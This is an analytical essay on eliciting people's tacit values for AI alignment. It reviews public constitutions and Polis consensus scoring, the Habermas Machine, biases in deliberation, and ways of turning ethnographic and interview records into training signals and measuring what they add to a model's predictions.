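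Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one standard. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. The standard model scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of direct comparisons, and the difference was barely statistically significant. One of the paper's tables labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, so the harmlessness scores are a poor basis for preferring either model.

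The public model's answers to opinion polls also resembled Americans' answers slightly less, by two or three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with its principles on impartiality. People had asked for a model that didn't share their opinions, so resemblance to the public is a bad measure of whether a model does what the public wants.

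Testing whether the model followed each principle would be a more direct measure, but the researchers had no way to do this. *C3AI* (2025) reported that nobody had yet investigated it for any model trained this way. Unlike the moral graph's participants, these participants also never compared principles with each other, so the constitution gives no guidance for when being friendly conflicts with being accurate.

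The project had a modest effect on a commercial model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting people with disabilities that came from the project. Its later consultation was a survey of 51,993 Americans, who chose their hopes for AI from a list of 17 and their fears from a list of 20 (Anthropic, 2026). A survey of this size gives precise percentages, but respondents couldn't add a hope that wasn't on the list or react to anyone else's.

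### What the consensus score favours

Huang and colleagues selected statements using a score built into Polis. The software first sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike. For each statement, it estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplies these estimates together. In The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the organization behind Polis describes the calculation, which for a statement $s$ is

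$$C(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g(s)}{2 + V_g(s)}$$

where $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed and $V_g$ is the number who voted. The added 1 and 2 prevent division by zero and set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 and everyone votes on two statements. The first gets 90 agreements from one group and 30 from the other. The second gets 60 from each. Both have 120 supporters, but their scores differ:

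$$\frac{91}{102} \times \frac{31}{102} \approx 0.27 \qquad\qquad \frac{61}{102} \times \frac{61}{102} \approx 0.36$$

The score therefore favours the statement with even support across groups. The Computational Democracy Project intends this so that even a small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring highly.

Huang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.723, far above what either statement would score, because they wanted 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's constitution contained. With two groups, a statement needed the agreement of about 85% of each, or of everyone in one and 72% of the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. That isn't quite right, because a statement that 60% of each group supported would have fallen well short of the cut-off. The high cut-off created a different problem, since it kept only statements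 that almost everybody already agreed on.

This is a bad filter for tacit values. Imagine that 40 members of a group of 400 have looked after an ageing parent, and that they alone reject the statement "The AI should take over tasks that older people find slow." If everyone else agrees, the statement has the support of 90% of that group and all of the other, so it is accepted. The carers' own statement, "The AI should leave a slow job to someone who wants to do it", might puzzle everybody else. Choosing "pass" lowers a statement's score as much as disagreeing, because the score depends on the share of voters who agree. The rule protects minorities that are large and consistent enough for the software to recognize as groups, but these 40 people probably vote like the rest of their group on everything else.

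Dividing people into one set of groups can also lead the score to favor a statement that most of the larger group didn't support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij et al., 2026) gives an example in which two groups contain 70% and 30% of the voters, and 60% of all voters approve of a statement. If 60% of each group approves, multiplying the approval rates gives a score of 0.36. If 43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one approve, the score is 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so it would rank the evenly supported statement higher.

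To score a statement, Blair and colleagues propose dividing the voters once for each of the other statements, into those who approved it and those who didn't. They then average how well the statement being scored does across these divisions. This would at least take into account the division between the 40 carers and everyone else, though only as one among many. On data from Polis and from French presidential elections, their rankings were less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's. But the method still rewards broad approval, so a value that few people recognize will score poorly.

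### The Habermas Machine

Groups can also write their statement together, with a model as mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Participants never speak to one another, and the system communicates with each of them privately, as some human mediators do.

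Usually five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each spends five minutes writing a short opinion. One language model turns the opinions into many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank these statements, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then read and rank a few of the best statements themselves. Each writes a criticism of the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements by the same process. Finally, members choose between the original winner and the best revision. The whole process takes about 15 minutes.

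In 75 groups, Tessler and colleagues had one member act as mediator, with training and a bonus for statements the group preferred. Groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, about 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were amateurs, and neither they nor the machine received criticisms in this experiment, so the result provides little evidence of how the system would compare with a professional.

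People preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. In a further experiment, they preferred revisions that used the members' criticisms to revisions that didn't. Asking for criticisms may be the most useful part of the system for eliciting tacit values, because a draft, like a contrast question in an interview, gives people something to object to. The son might not mention his mother in his opinion but object when the draft says that robots should "relieve older people of kitchen work".

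Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine, but didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. Groups also showed signs of converging when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may be due more to mediation than to the AI.

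### Whose views survive in a group statement

Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side by placing opinions and statements on a numerical scale from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of a group on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, apparently because minorities criticized the first drafts and the machine revised them in response.

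That is good evidence that the machine's statements don't simply favor the majority. But a position on a line shows only which side someone is on, not why. Suppose two members oppose letting a robot do the chopping, one because it might injure someone and the other because the job belongs to the mother. A statement that mentioned only safety could give their side full weight and still omit the second member's reason. Independent raters found no significant difference between machine and human statements in whether they included the minority view, so such omissions may be a problem for any short summary.

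Opinions also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved further when more of the statements they read leaned towards the majority, so people may have found the majority's arguments better. The shift still matters for elicitation, because a survey taken after deliberation would find fewer people with the minority's view than one taken before.

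Some critics reject agreement as an aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organized around reaching it. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a settled disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. This reply works for statements that do describe the disagreement, but the system selects statements by predicted rankings, so a vague statement that nobody objects to could rank above an accurate one that a few people dislike.

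Larger groups would make this worse. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and other members of the same team warn that a statement for a very large group might be short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. People could check the statement at each stage, which is an advantage. But if one person at every table had cared for an ageing parent, each of those 100 people would be outnumbered nine to one, and their view could disappear in the first round.

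*Habermolt* (2026) addresses another limit on scale, the time people need to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, by having AI representatives deliberate for them. A representative can argue for any view its owner has given it, but it can't be surprised by the sister's remark and remember something about its own mother. Delegation therefore removes the part of deliberation most likely to bring out a tacit value.

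### Articulate speakers

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that discussion favours people who are already privileged, because they are more practised at giving calm, general reasons and others are more inclined to listen to them. She pointed to research on American juries, where men and people of higher status talked more and were more likely to lead. If she is right, deliberation would restore the bias that elicitation was supposed to correct, since the people who dominate a discussion are much like the people who write most of the text AI is trained on.

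*Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), by Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker, supports her concern but shows that the problem depends on the decision rule. They assigned people to 94 groups of five to discuss how to distribute income, and varied the number of women and whether the group had to decide by majority or unanimously. Where women were outnumbered and the majority decided, they spoke much less than their share. The gap disappeared when a group with few women had to be unanimous, or when a group with many women decided by majority. Requiring unanimity gives a minority more reason to speak and the others more reason to listen, because the group needs the minority's consent.

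Requiring unanimity doesn't always solve the problem, because it didn't close the gap where women were already the majority. It can also pressure a lone dissenter to give in so that the session can end. A practical lesson for elicitation is to avoid having only one member of any group in the room, as STELA did by holding separate sessions. However, this couldn't equalize education or confidence within each session.

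Moderators may help too. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined small groups in 21 deliberative polls and found that opinions didn't regularly move towards those of men, the better educated or the better off. This is reassuring, though Fishkin invented the method. The study also had no unmoderated groups for comparison, so it can't show that moderation was the reason. And it measured opinions rather than speech. That is the right measure for an ordinary poll, but a participant who says nothing all weekend can keep her opinion, and so avoid being dominated, without telling anyone what she takes for granted.

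Sanders recommended that people give testimony, telling their own stories instead of arguing for a common position. That would suit the mother, who might have no view on kitchen robots in general but could describe the Sunday when her daughter took the knife. In *Is Telling Stories Good for Democracy?* (2006), Francesca Polletta and John Lee studied online discussions about rebuilding the World Trade Center site. They found that stories helped people put forward unfamiliar views and find unexpected agreement, but that people were less willing to tell them when discussing technical policy matters. Moderators would therefore have to ask for stories, and whoever turned the discussion into principles would have to keep the stories too.

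AI mediation removes interruptions and disapproving looks, but it makes people depend on their writing. Opinions in the Habermas Machine experiments averaged 65 words. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues point out that the model may predict rankings less accurately for people who struggle to express their views or write in non-standard English, so a formally equal vote could still favour articulate people. They suggest showing people the predictions so that they can correct them, or giving each person an AI coach that asks clarifying questions. Coaching might help the mother a good deal, but a coach could also steer her, as the chatbot did in the abortion interview. Tessler and colleagues warn that the rapport a coach builds could make manipulation easier.

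### Recruitment, cost and framing

The cost of deliberation varies widely. STELA paid each participant $150, or $6,600 in all, not counting the moderator, recruiters and experts. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, or nearly £5,000 per member. The Habermas Machine takes each person about an hour for three questions, and there is no mediator to pay. The price reflects how much contact participants have with one another, so the cheapest methods give one person's remarks the fewest chances to draw out another's values.

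People like the mother were unlikely to take part in any of the AI projects. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They cite a figure that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, so the filter could have removed a large part of the public. People over 65 were underrepresented in the main Habermas Machine samples. Tessler and colleagues also recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK for a virtual assembly, and the results were similar. The assembly met for three one-hour sessions without expert witnesses.

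*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A system that mediates fairly among participants could therefore still miss the views of those who distrust AI most.

Organizers also influence the result before anyone speaks. In the pilots for the public constitution, participants who saw no example statements were often confused and proposed things outside the project's scope, so Huang and colleagues wrote some. They argue that their 21 examples can't have mattered much among 275 statements, because mainly the first voters saw them. But those voters wrote statements that later voters saw, so the influence could have spread. Running the process twice with different examples would show how much they matter. The researchers also removed the statement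 "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything. This made sense for training but discarded evidence of what someone cared about.

Organizers could preserve more minority values by publishing several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* cites work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. If a tenth of the participants thought a robot should let an old woman prepare her own carrots, one statement in ten could express that view. But those participants would first have to realize they held it, which depends partly on the question the organizers ask. If the question were how robots can make cooking easier for older people, most participants would discuss knives and lifting, and the son might well agree with everything they said.

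## Turning the records into training data and checking what they add

Developers can get a record into a model in four main ways. They can train the model on the record as text, turn it into labels for a reward model, condense it into written principles, or show it to the model when someone asks for help.

Suppose the family let the anthropologist record sound in the kitchen on the Sunday when she picked up a carrot. On the recording, the son says "Leave it, she's got it." His mother's knife stops for two seconds and starts again, and then nobody speaks for half a minute.

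### From the recording to the page

Most of these routes begin with a transcript. An ordinary one would include the son's five words but omit the sharpness in his voice, the break in the chopping and the half-minute of silence, so a reader couldn't tell whether he was annoyed, joking or putting a guest at ease. It also wouldn't show that his mother was close enough to hear, which matters because he might have explained himself more frankly if she had been out of the room.

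Linguists who study conversation can transcribe pauses and changes in pitch, but the work is slow, and they would still have to decide which details, such as a knife, to mention. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) suggest that tone, hesitation and emphasis in voice recordings could reveal values, though their own study used typed chats. Some models now accept audio, so they would not need a transcript. Brain signals can avoid words altogether, as in the robot experiments that used EEG as a reward, but the robot received only a number between 0 and 1 from the person's brain.

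Researchers may remove more when they prepare documents for a model. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* removed figures, captions and footnotes from ethnographies before giving them to the models. In an account of a family's Sundays, the ethnographer might mention the fever only in a footnote.

### Text for training

The simplest method is to add the anthropologist's notes to a model's training text. This can preserve whole episodes, along with the exceptions. But the notes are mixed in with billions of other sentences, and nothing marks them as important. Prose also misrepresents how long things took. The son's hour of waiting might take up one sentence and his five sharp words a paragraph, because a writer has little to describe when nothing happens.

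In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether descriptive text teaches a model more about a culture than survey answers do. They defined each of ten cultures by a language and one or two countries. For each culture, they adapted three open models using answers to the World Values Survey, Wikipedia articles, a collection of norms and everyday situations called NormAd, or some combination of these. Each adapted version then classified 68,607 texts from all ten cultures as offensive or not.

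If a model has learned something specific to Korea, the Korean version should do best on the Korean texts. Adilazuarda and colleagues measure this with a distinctiveness score:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cultures, and $M_{j,i}$ is how well the version for culture $j$ does on texts from culture $i$. If the Korean version scores 0.40 on Korean texts and the best of the ten versions scores 0.50 on them, Korea contributes 0.80 to the average. A result of 1 means that every culture's own version scores at least as high on that culture's texts as any other version.

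| Training material | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that adding narratives consistently makes the models more distinctive. Their figures support this only for NormAd. Adding Wikipedia lowered the score for two of the three models, and using all three sources never scored higher than using the survey alone. The measure is also flawed because ten identical versions would tie on every test and score a perfect 1.

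On the task itself, adding NormAd to the survey raised Llama's score from 29.6 to 40.9 out of 100 but hardly changed the other two. Some of Llama's improvement may be unrelated to culture. Training on the survey alone cut its share of unusable answers from 21% to 11%, which the researchers attribute to better instruction-following. Training on narratives alone could also do damage, as Gemma scored 8 on a general-knowledge test after training on NormAd, compared with 45 after training on the survey.

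The result modestly supports the idea that models learn more from norms attached to situations than from average survey answers. It provides little evidence about fieldwork, because somebody had already written down every norm in NormAd, and judging offensive language is a very different skill from knowing when to leave a knife alone.

### Labels for a reward model

To make a label from the carrot episode, a developer could write two things a kitchen assistant might say, "Shall I finish those?" and "I'll lay the table." An annotator who knows the recording marks the second as better, and the reward model learns to score it higher. The label doesn't record why the second is better or when the first would be, and the setting is included only if someone writes it into the prompt. The developer therefore needs another pair for the Sunday with the fever, and another for the heavy pot. Cases where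 the best response may be to say nothing are even harder to label, because collections of paired answers seldom include an empty one.

Producing such labels in bulk means reading many records and coding what they contain. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* tested seven models on this task, asking them to judge 121 features, such as whether people danced, in 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. It scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported features that were really there with the share of real features that the model found.

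On the main set of 115 features, the best average score was 0.41, though the paper gives 0.47 in one place. The best models scored above 0.60 on a ritual's purpose, such as a funeral or an initiation, and on movement, such as dancing. They scored below 0.30 on features that require interpretation, including psychological discomfort and arousal.

People also found some features hard to code. Two coders working independently agreed almost perfectly on whether people sang in unison (a kappa of 0.92) but poorly on whether they moved in rhythm in some other way (0.25). Models tended to do worse where the coders disagreed, but this comparison covered only six features.

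The human coders mostly missed things that were in the texts, whereas the models often reported things that weren't, especially in longer texts. This is a problem for thick description, because the detail that helps a person understand a scene also gives a model more chances to report something that isn't in it. A model coding the kitchen notes would probably get the carrying of the pot right but have more trouble with the son's restraint, which it might report whenever anyone sat down.

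These scores are dated, since newer models have overtaken the ones tested, which included GPT-5 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also gave the models no worked examples, although these often help. One expert supplied nearly all of the answer key for the main set, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. The difference between visible and interpreted features is more likely to persist, since people show it too.

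### Thick description at scale

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues are more hopeful about using models for interpretation in *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025). They argue that hospitals, schools and social media platforms rely on thin measures, such as length of stay or number of shares, because only people could write and interpret thick descriptions, and there were never enough people to do it. They think language models could now do some of this work.

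The most concrete suggestion from Kommers and colleagues concerns qualitative coding. Normally, a researcher defines what to look for and sets a scale, such as 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present), and trained assistants use it to score each text. Kommers and colleagues propose that a model write a new definition for each situation and apply it, while professional coders check a sample of the results.

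They report no experiment, and they want to make cultural context visible to institutions, not to put it into models. But a developer could use the same procedure to turn field notes into labels. The results on rituals suggest that models are weakest at the interpretive judgements this requires. Having the model write the definitions adds another problem, because it will tend to look for what it already treats as important. It might define "helping" well for the kitchen but leave out holding back entirely. Coders who checked its labels would catch mistakes about help, but they might not notice that a category was missing.

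Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that a system might apply one culture's standard everywhere while appearing sensitive to context, and that if it worked, a government could use it to search people's private writing for disloyal thoughts. They also want to keep what something means to people separate from how much it means to them, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure that ends in a score from 0 to 3.

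### Written principles

A list of principles is much shorter than a set of labels, and anyone can read it and object. Collective Constitutional AI used one-sentence principles. The anthropologist's year of notes might become "Let older people do things for themselves," but an assistant that followed this literally would not help the mother lift a full pot of soup.

A longer principle keeps more of the evidence. One example is "Don't take over a slow job from someone who wants to do it, unless she asks, she is ill, or the job would be hard for anybody." The exceptions came from different methods, since the anthropologist saw what happened during the fever and the interviewer heard about the pot.

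Even this version leaves out that nobody in the kitchen ever mentions the rule. An assistant that told the mother, "I'll leave the carrots to you, because I know your independence matters," would spoil the afternoon even though it was following the principle.

### Records supplied at the time of use

A developer can also leave the model as it is and include the record with the user's question. If the son asks how to speed up the soup, the assistant also receives what he said about the knife in his interview. This keeps the reasons and exceptions together, and he can correct or delete the record later. But it helps only people who have such a record, and the model still has to connect a remark about a knife to a question about soup.

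Yun and colleagues used their Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT) to study how well a model could infer people's values from material of this kind. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through their own networks. Over about a month, participants exchanged an average of 159 messages each with a chatbot that behaved like a friend and had no instructions about values. They also completed a 57-item questionnaire that divides Schwartz's values into 19. A model that had read the chats then answered the same items on each person's behalf.

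The model matched the person's answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Random guessing would come within one point between a third and a half of the time. Across the 19 values, the two sets of scores had a moderate correlation of about 0.58.

The model overstated how much people cared about self-direction and understated how much they cared about tradition. Yun and colleagues think it probably learned this tendency from its training data. If so, it filled gaps in the chats with assumptions from other people's text. The topics may also have contributed, since young people chatting about games and exams have few occasions to mention tradition.

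For tacit values, the most worrying mistakes came from what people hadn't said. One man rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6 in importance, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. This is the same mistake as concluding from web text that people are seldom on time. The son could chat for a month without mentioning who cuts the carrots, and a model could take his silence for indifference.

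Even so, 13 of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. When they compared unlabelled charts of their values, 15 chose the one based on their own questionnaire over the one based on the model's answers. Yun and colleagues say they studied how people perceive such a system, not whether it was right.

### Measuring what a record adds

The VAPT figures show how well the model did after reading the chats, but not how much the chats helped, because Yun and colleagues don't compare the model with one that answered the questionnaire without reading them. Most people rate kindness to those close to them above power over others, so a model that gave everyone the same typical answers might also have achieved a moderate correlation.

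The missing figure is the chats' incremental validity, or what they add to the evidence already available. Let $A$ be the accuracy of a model's predictions, $T$ what a text-trained model can already work out, and $R$ the new record. Then the gain is

$$\Delta = A(T + R) - A(T)$$

To measure what a record adds, researchers collect choices or judgements and keep them hidden from the model. The model predicts them first without the record, then with it. The first predictions should come before anyone consults the record, because researchers who have read it may pick questions that it happens to answer. Researchers should also use a current model, since a record that helps an old model may contain only information that a newer one already has.

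Suppose the anthropologist writes notes on 20 families. She then returns and observes ten more moments in each family when a son or daughter could have stepped in to help. Without her notes, a model correctly predicts what happens in 130 of these 200 moments, or 65%. With them, it correctly predicts 150, or 75%, so the notes improve its accuracy by ten percentage points.

She could then swap each family's notes for another family's. If the model still predicted 70% correctly, about half the gain would come from general information about families and half from information specific to each family. Both could be evidence of tacit values, but only the second would require visiting every home.

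According to *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models that predicted people's personalities from their writing often stayed close to what is typical of the population, and a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual. If most people score near 3 on a five-point scale for patience, a model that predicts 3 for everyone will have a small error but can't tell a patient person from an impatient one.

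The simulations in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) were 73.4% accurate with no information about the person, 74.6% with demographics and 74.8% with detailed personal data. On a different metric, though, simulations with the detailed data did markedly better than those with demographics. Researchers who report only one measure could therefore make the same record look useful or useless.

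A new record also has to improve predictions beyond what researchers can get from the data they already have. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), simulations based on existing survey panels reached accuracy comparable to that of published simulations based on interviews or surveys collected for the purpose. If adding a two-hour interview to the son's old survey answers doesn't improve predictions of his choices, the interview has no incremental validity, even if it seems revealing. Park and colleagues' interviews had incremental validity for survey answers but not for games played for money.

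### An hour's interview and 25 dilemmas

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) ran a test much like this one on choices between competing values. An AI interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked ten open questions that invited stories about different areas of life and personality, then three to five follow-ups based on the answers. Participants then faced 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

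| Basis for the prediction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with the ten main answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the whole interview | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with the interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Su and colleagues estimate that their results rule out improvements of more than about three percentage points. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, the fixed questions worked about as well as the tailored ones.

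To find out where the information was lost, they had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. In the rest, GPT-5 had overlooked a relevant passage, failed to combine several, or drawn the wrong conclusion from one.

An auditor who knows the answer may find evidence for it in hindsight, so Su and colleagues also ran an audit in which Claude saw only the transcripts and the questions. Claude found relevant evidence about half the time. In those cases, the option favoured by the evidence matched the person's actual choice only 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched it 48% of the time.

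Adding the tailored follow-ups did help GPT-5 identify people's Myers-Briggs personality types, raising its success rate from 33% to 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. An hour-long interview with the son might show that he is patient and devoted to his family, but someone with those traits could either stay in his chair or jump up to help.

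They recommend short questions about what people have done in situations that resemble the decision. The contrast questions about the knife and the pot are examples. Their own fixed follow-up questions, such as one about a forced compromise, were somewhat similar but didn't improve accuracy. It is still unclear whether questions about more similar situations would do better.

The sample was small, and detecting a gain half as large would take roughly four times as many participants, or about 180. The dilemmas were also hypothetical. Participants answered each one only once, so it isn't clear how often they would have given the same answer again. If people choose almost at random in such cases, no record could predict their answers.

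### If models already know

A rival view is that models already infer most unstated values from clues in text, because they have processed far more text than any anthropologist could read. If so, months of fieldwork might produce only answers the model would have given if asked.

The test could confirm this view if the model gained little from the record and also predicted well without it, ideally about as well as people's own earlier answers do. GPT-5 predicted responses to the dilemmas badly both with and without the interviews, so its failure to improve doesn't show that it already knew what mattered to these people.

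The same results give the rival view some support on shared values. Without any information about the participants, GPT-5 predicted their choices nearly as well as always guessing their most common answer would, so it was fairly accurate about what people like them usually choose. But Su and colleagues recruited through campus networks and online media, where people who write a lot are easy to find. A test of elicitation should report the gain separately for people who, like the mother, seldom write, because an average over everyone could hide a large improvement for those few.

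### Agreement between methods

Researchers often defend a new method by showing that its results agree with those of an older one. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske explained that this can be weak evidence, since two methods may agree because they have the same faults. For example, a son who thinks of himself as patient will say so in a questionnaire, a diary and an interview, whether or not he is patient.

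Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure several traits by several methods and compare the correlations. Suppose that patience measured by questionnaire correlates at 0.6 with patience measured by interview, but also at 0.6 with honesty measured by questionnaire. People who like to describe themselves favourably would produce both figures, so the first is weak evidence that either method measures patience. It would be more convincing if the son's account of his patience matched what an observer saw in the kitchen more closely than it matched his account of his honesty.

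In VAPT, both the chats and the questionnaire were self-reports, so the correlation of 0.58 between them is weak evidence, and a higher one would be too. Using the same language model for several steps, as Anthropic did in its interviews with Claude users, can introduce another shared fault.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. One of Yun and colleagues' participants saw how the model had answered for her and decided that she had misread some of the questionnaire, so some of her own answers, which were used to check the model, were wrong.

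### Behaviour and endorsement

The test also depends on what researchers ask the model to predict. Behaviour is imperfect evidence of tacit values, because people act on those values but also act out of tiredness or habit, or because they have no alternative. If the son snaps at his mother after a bad week, a model that predicted this would score better on the test, but an assistant that used his outburst as a guide to how to treat her would be a worse assistant.

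Asking people what they endorse lets them disown such lapses, but their endorsement is easy to influence. The man who had rated his country's security 5 out of 6 accepted the model's explanation for giving it 2, that he didn't really think about it. Yun and colleagues think he trusted a fluent machine too much. He may equally have learned something true about himself, and the study can't show which explanation is right.

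Researchers can test whether a record improves predictions of what the son does, what he approves of, or both. A record that improves only predictions of what he does may have captured just a habit, while one that improves only predictions of what he approves of may have captured an ideal or a flattering story. When he does one thing and endorses another, researchers should talk to him again, and to his mother, since neither measure includes her opinion of who should hold the knife.
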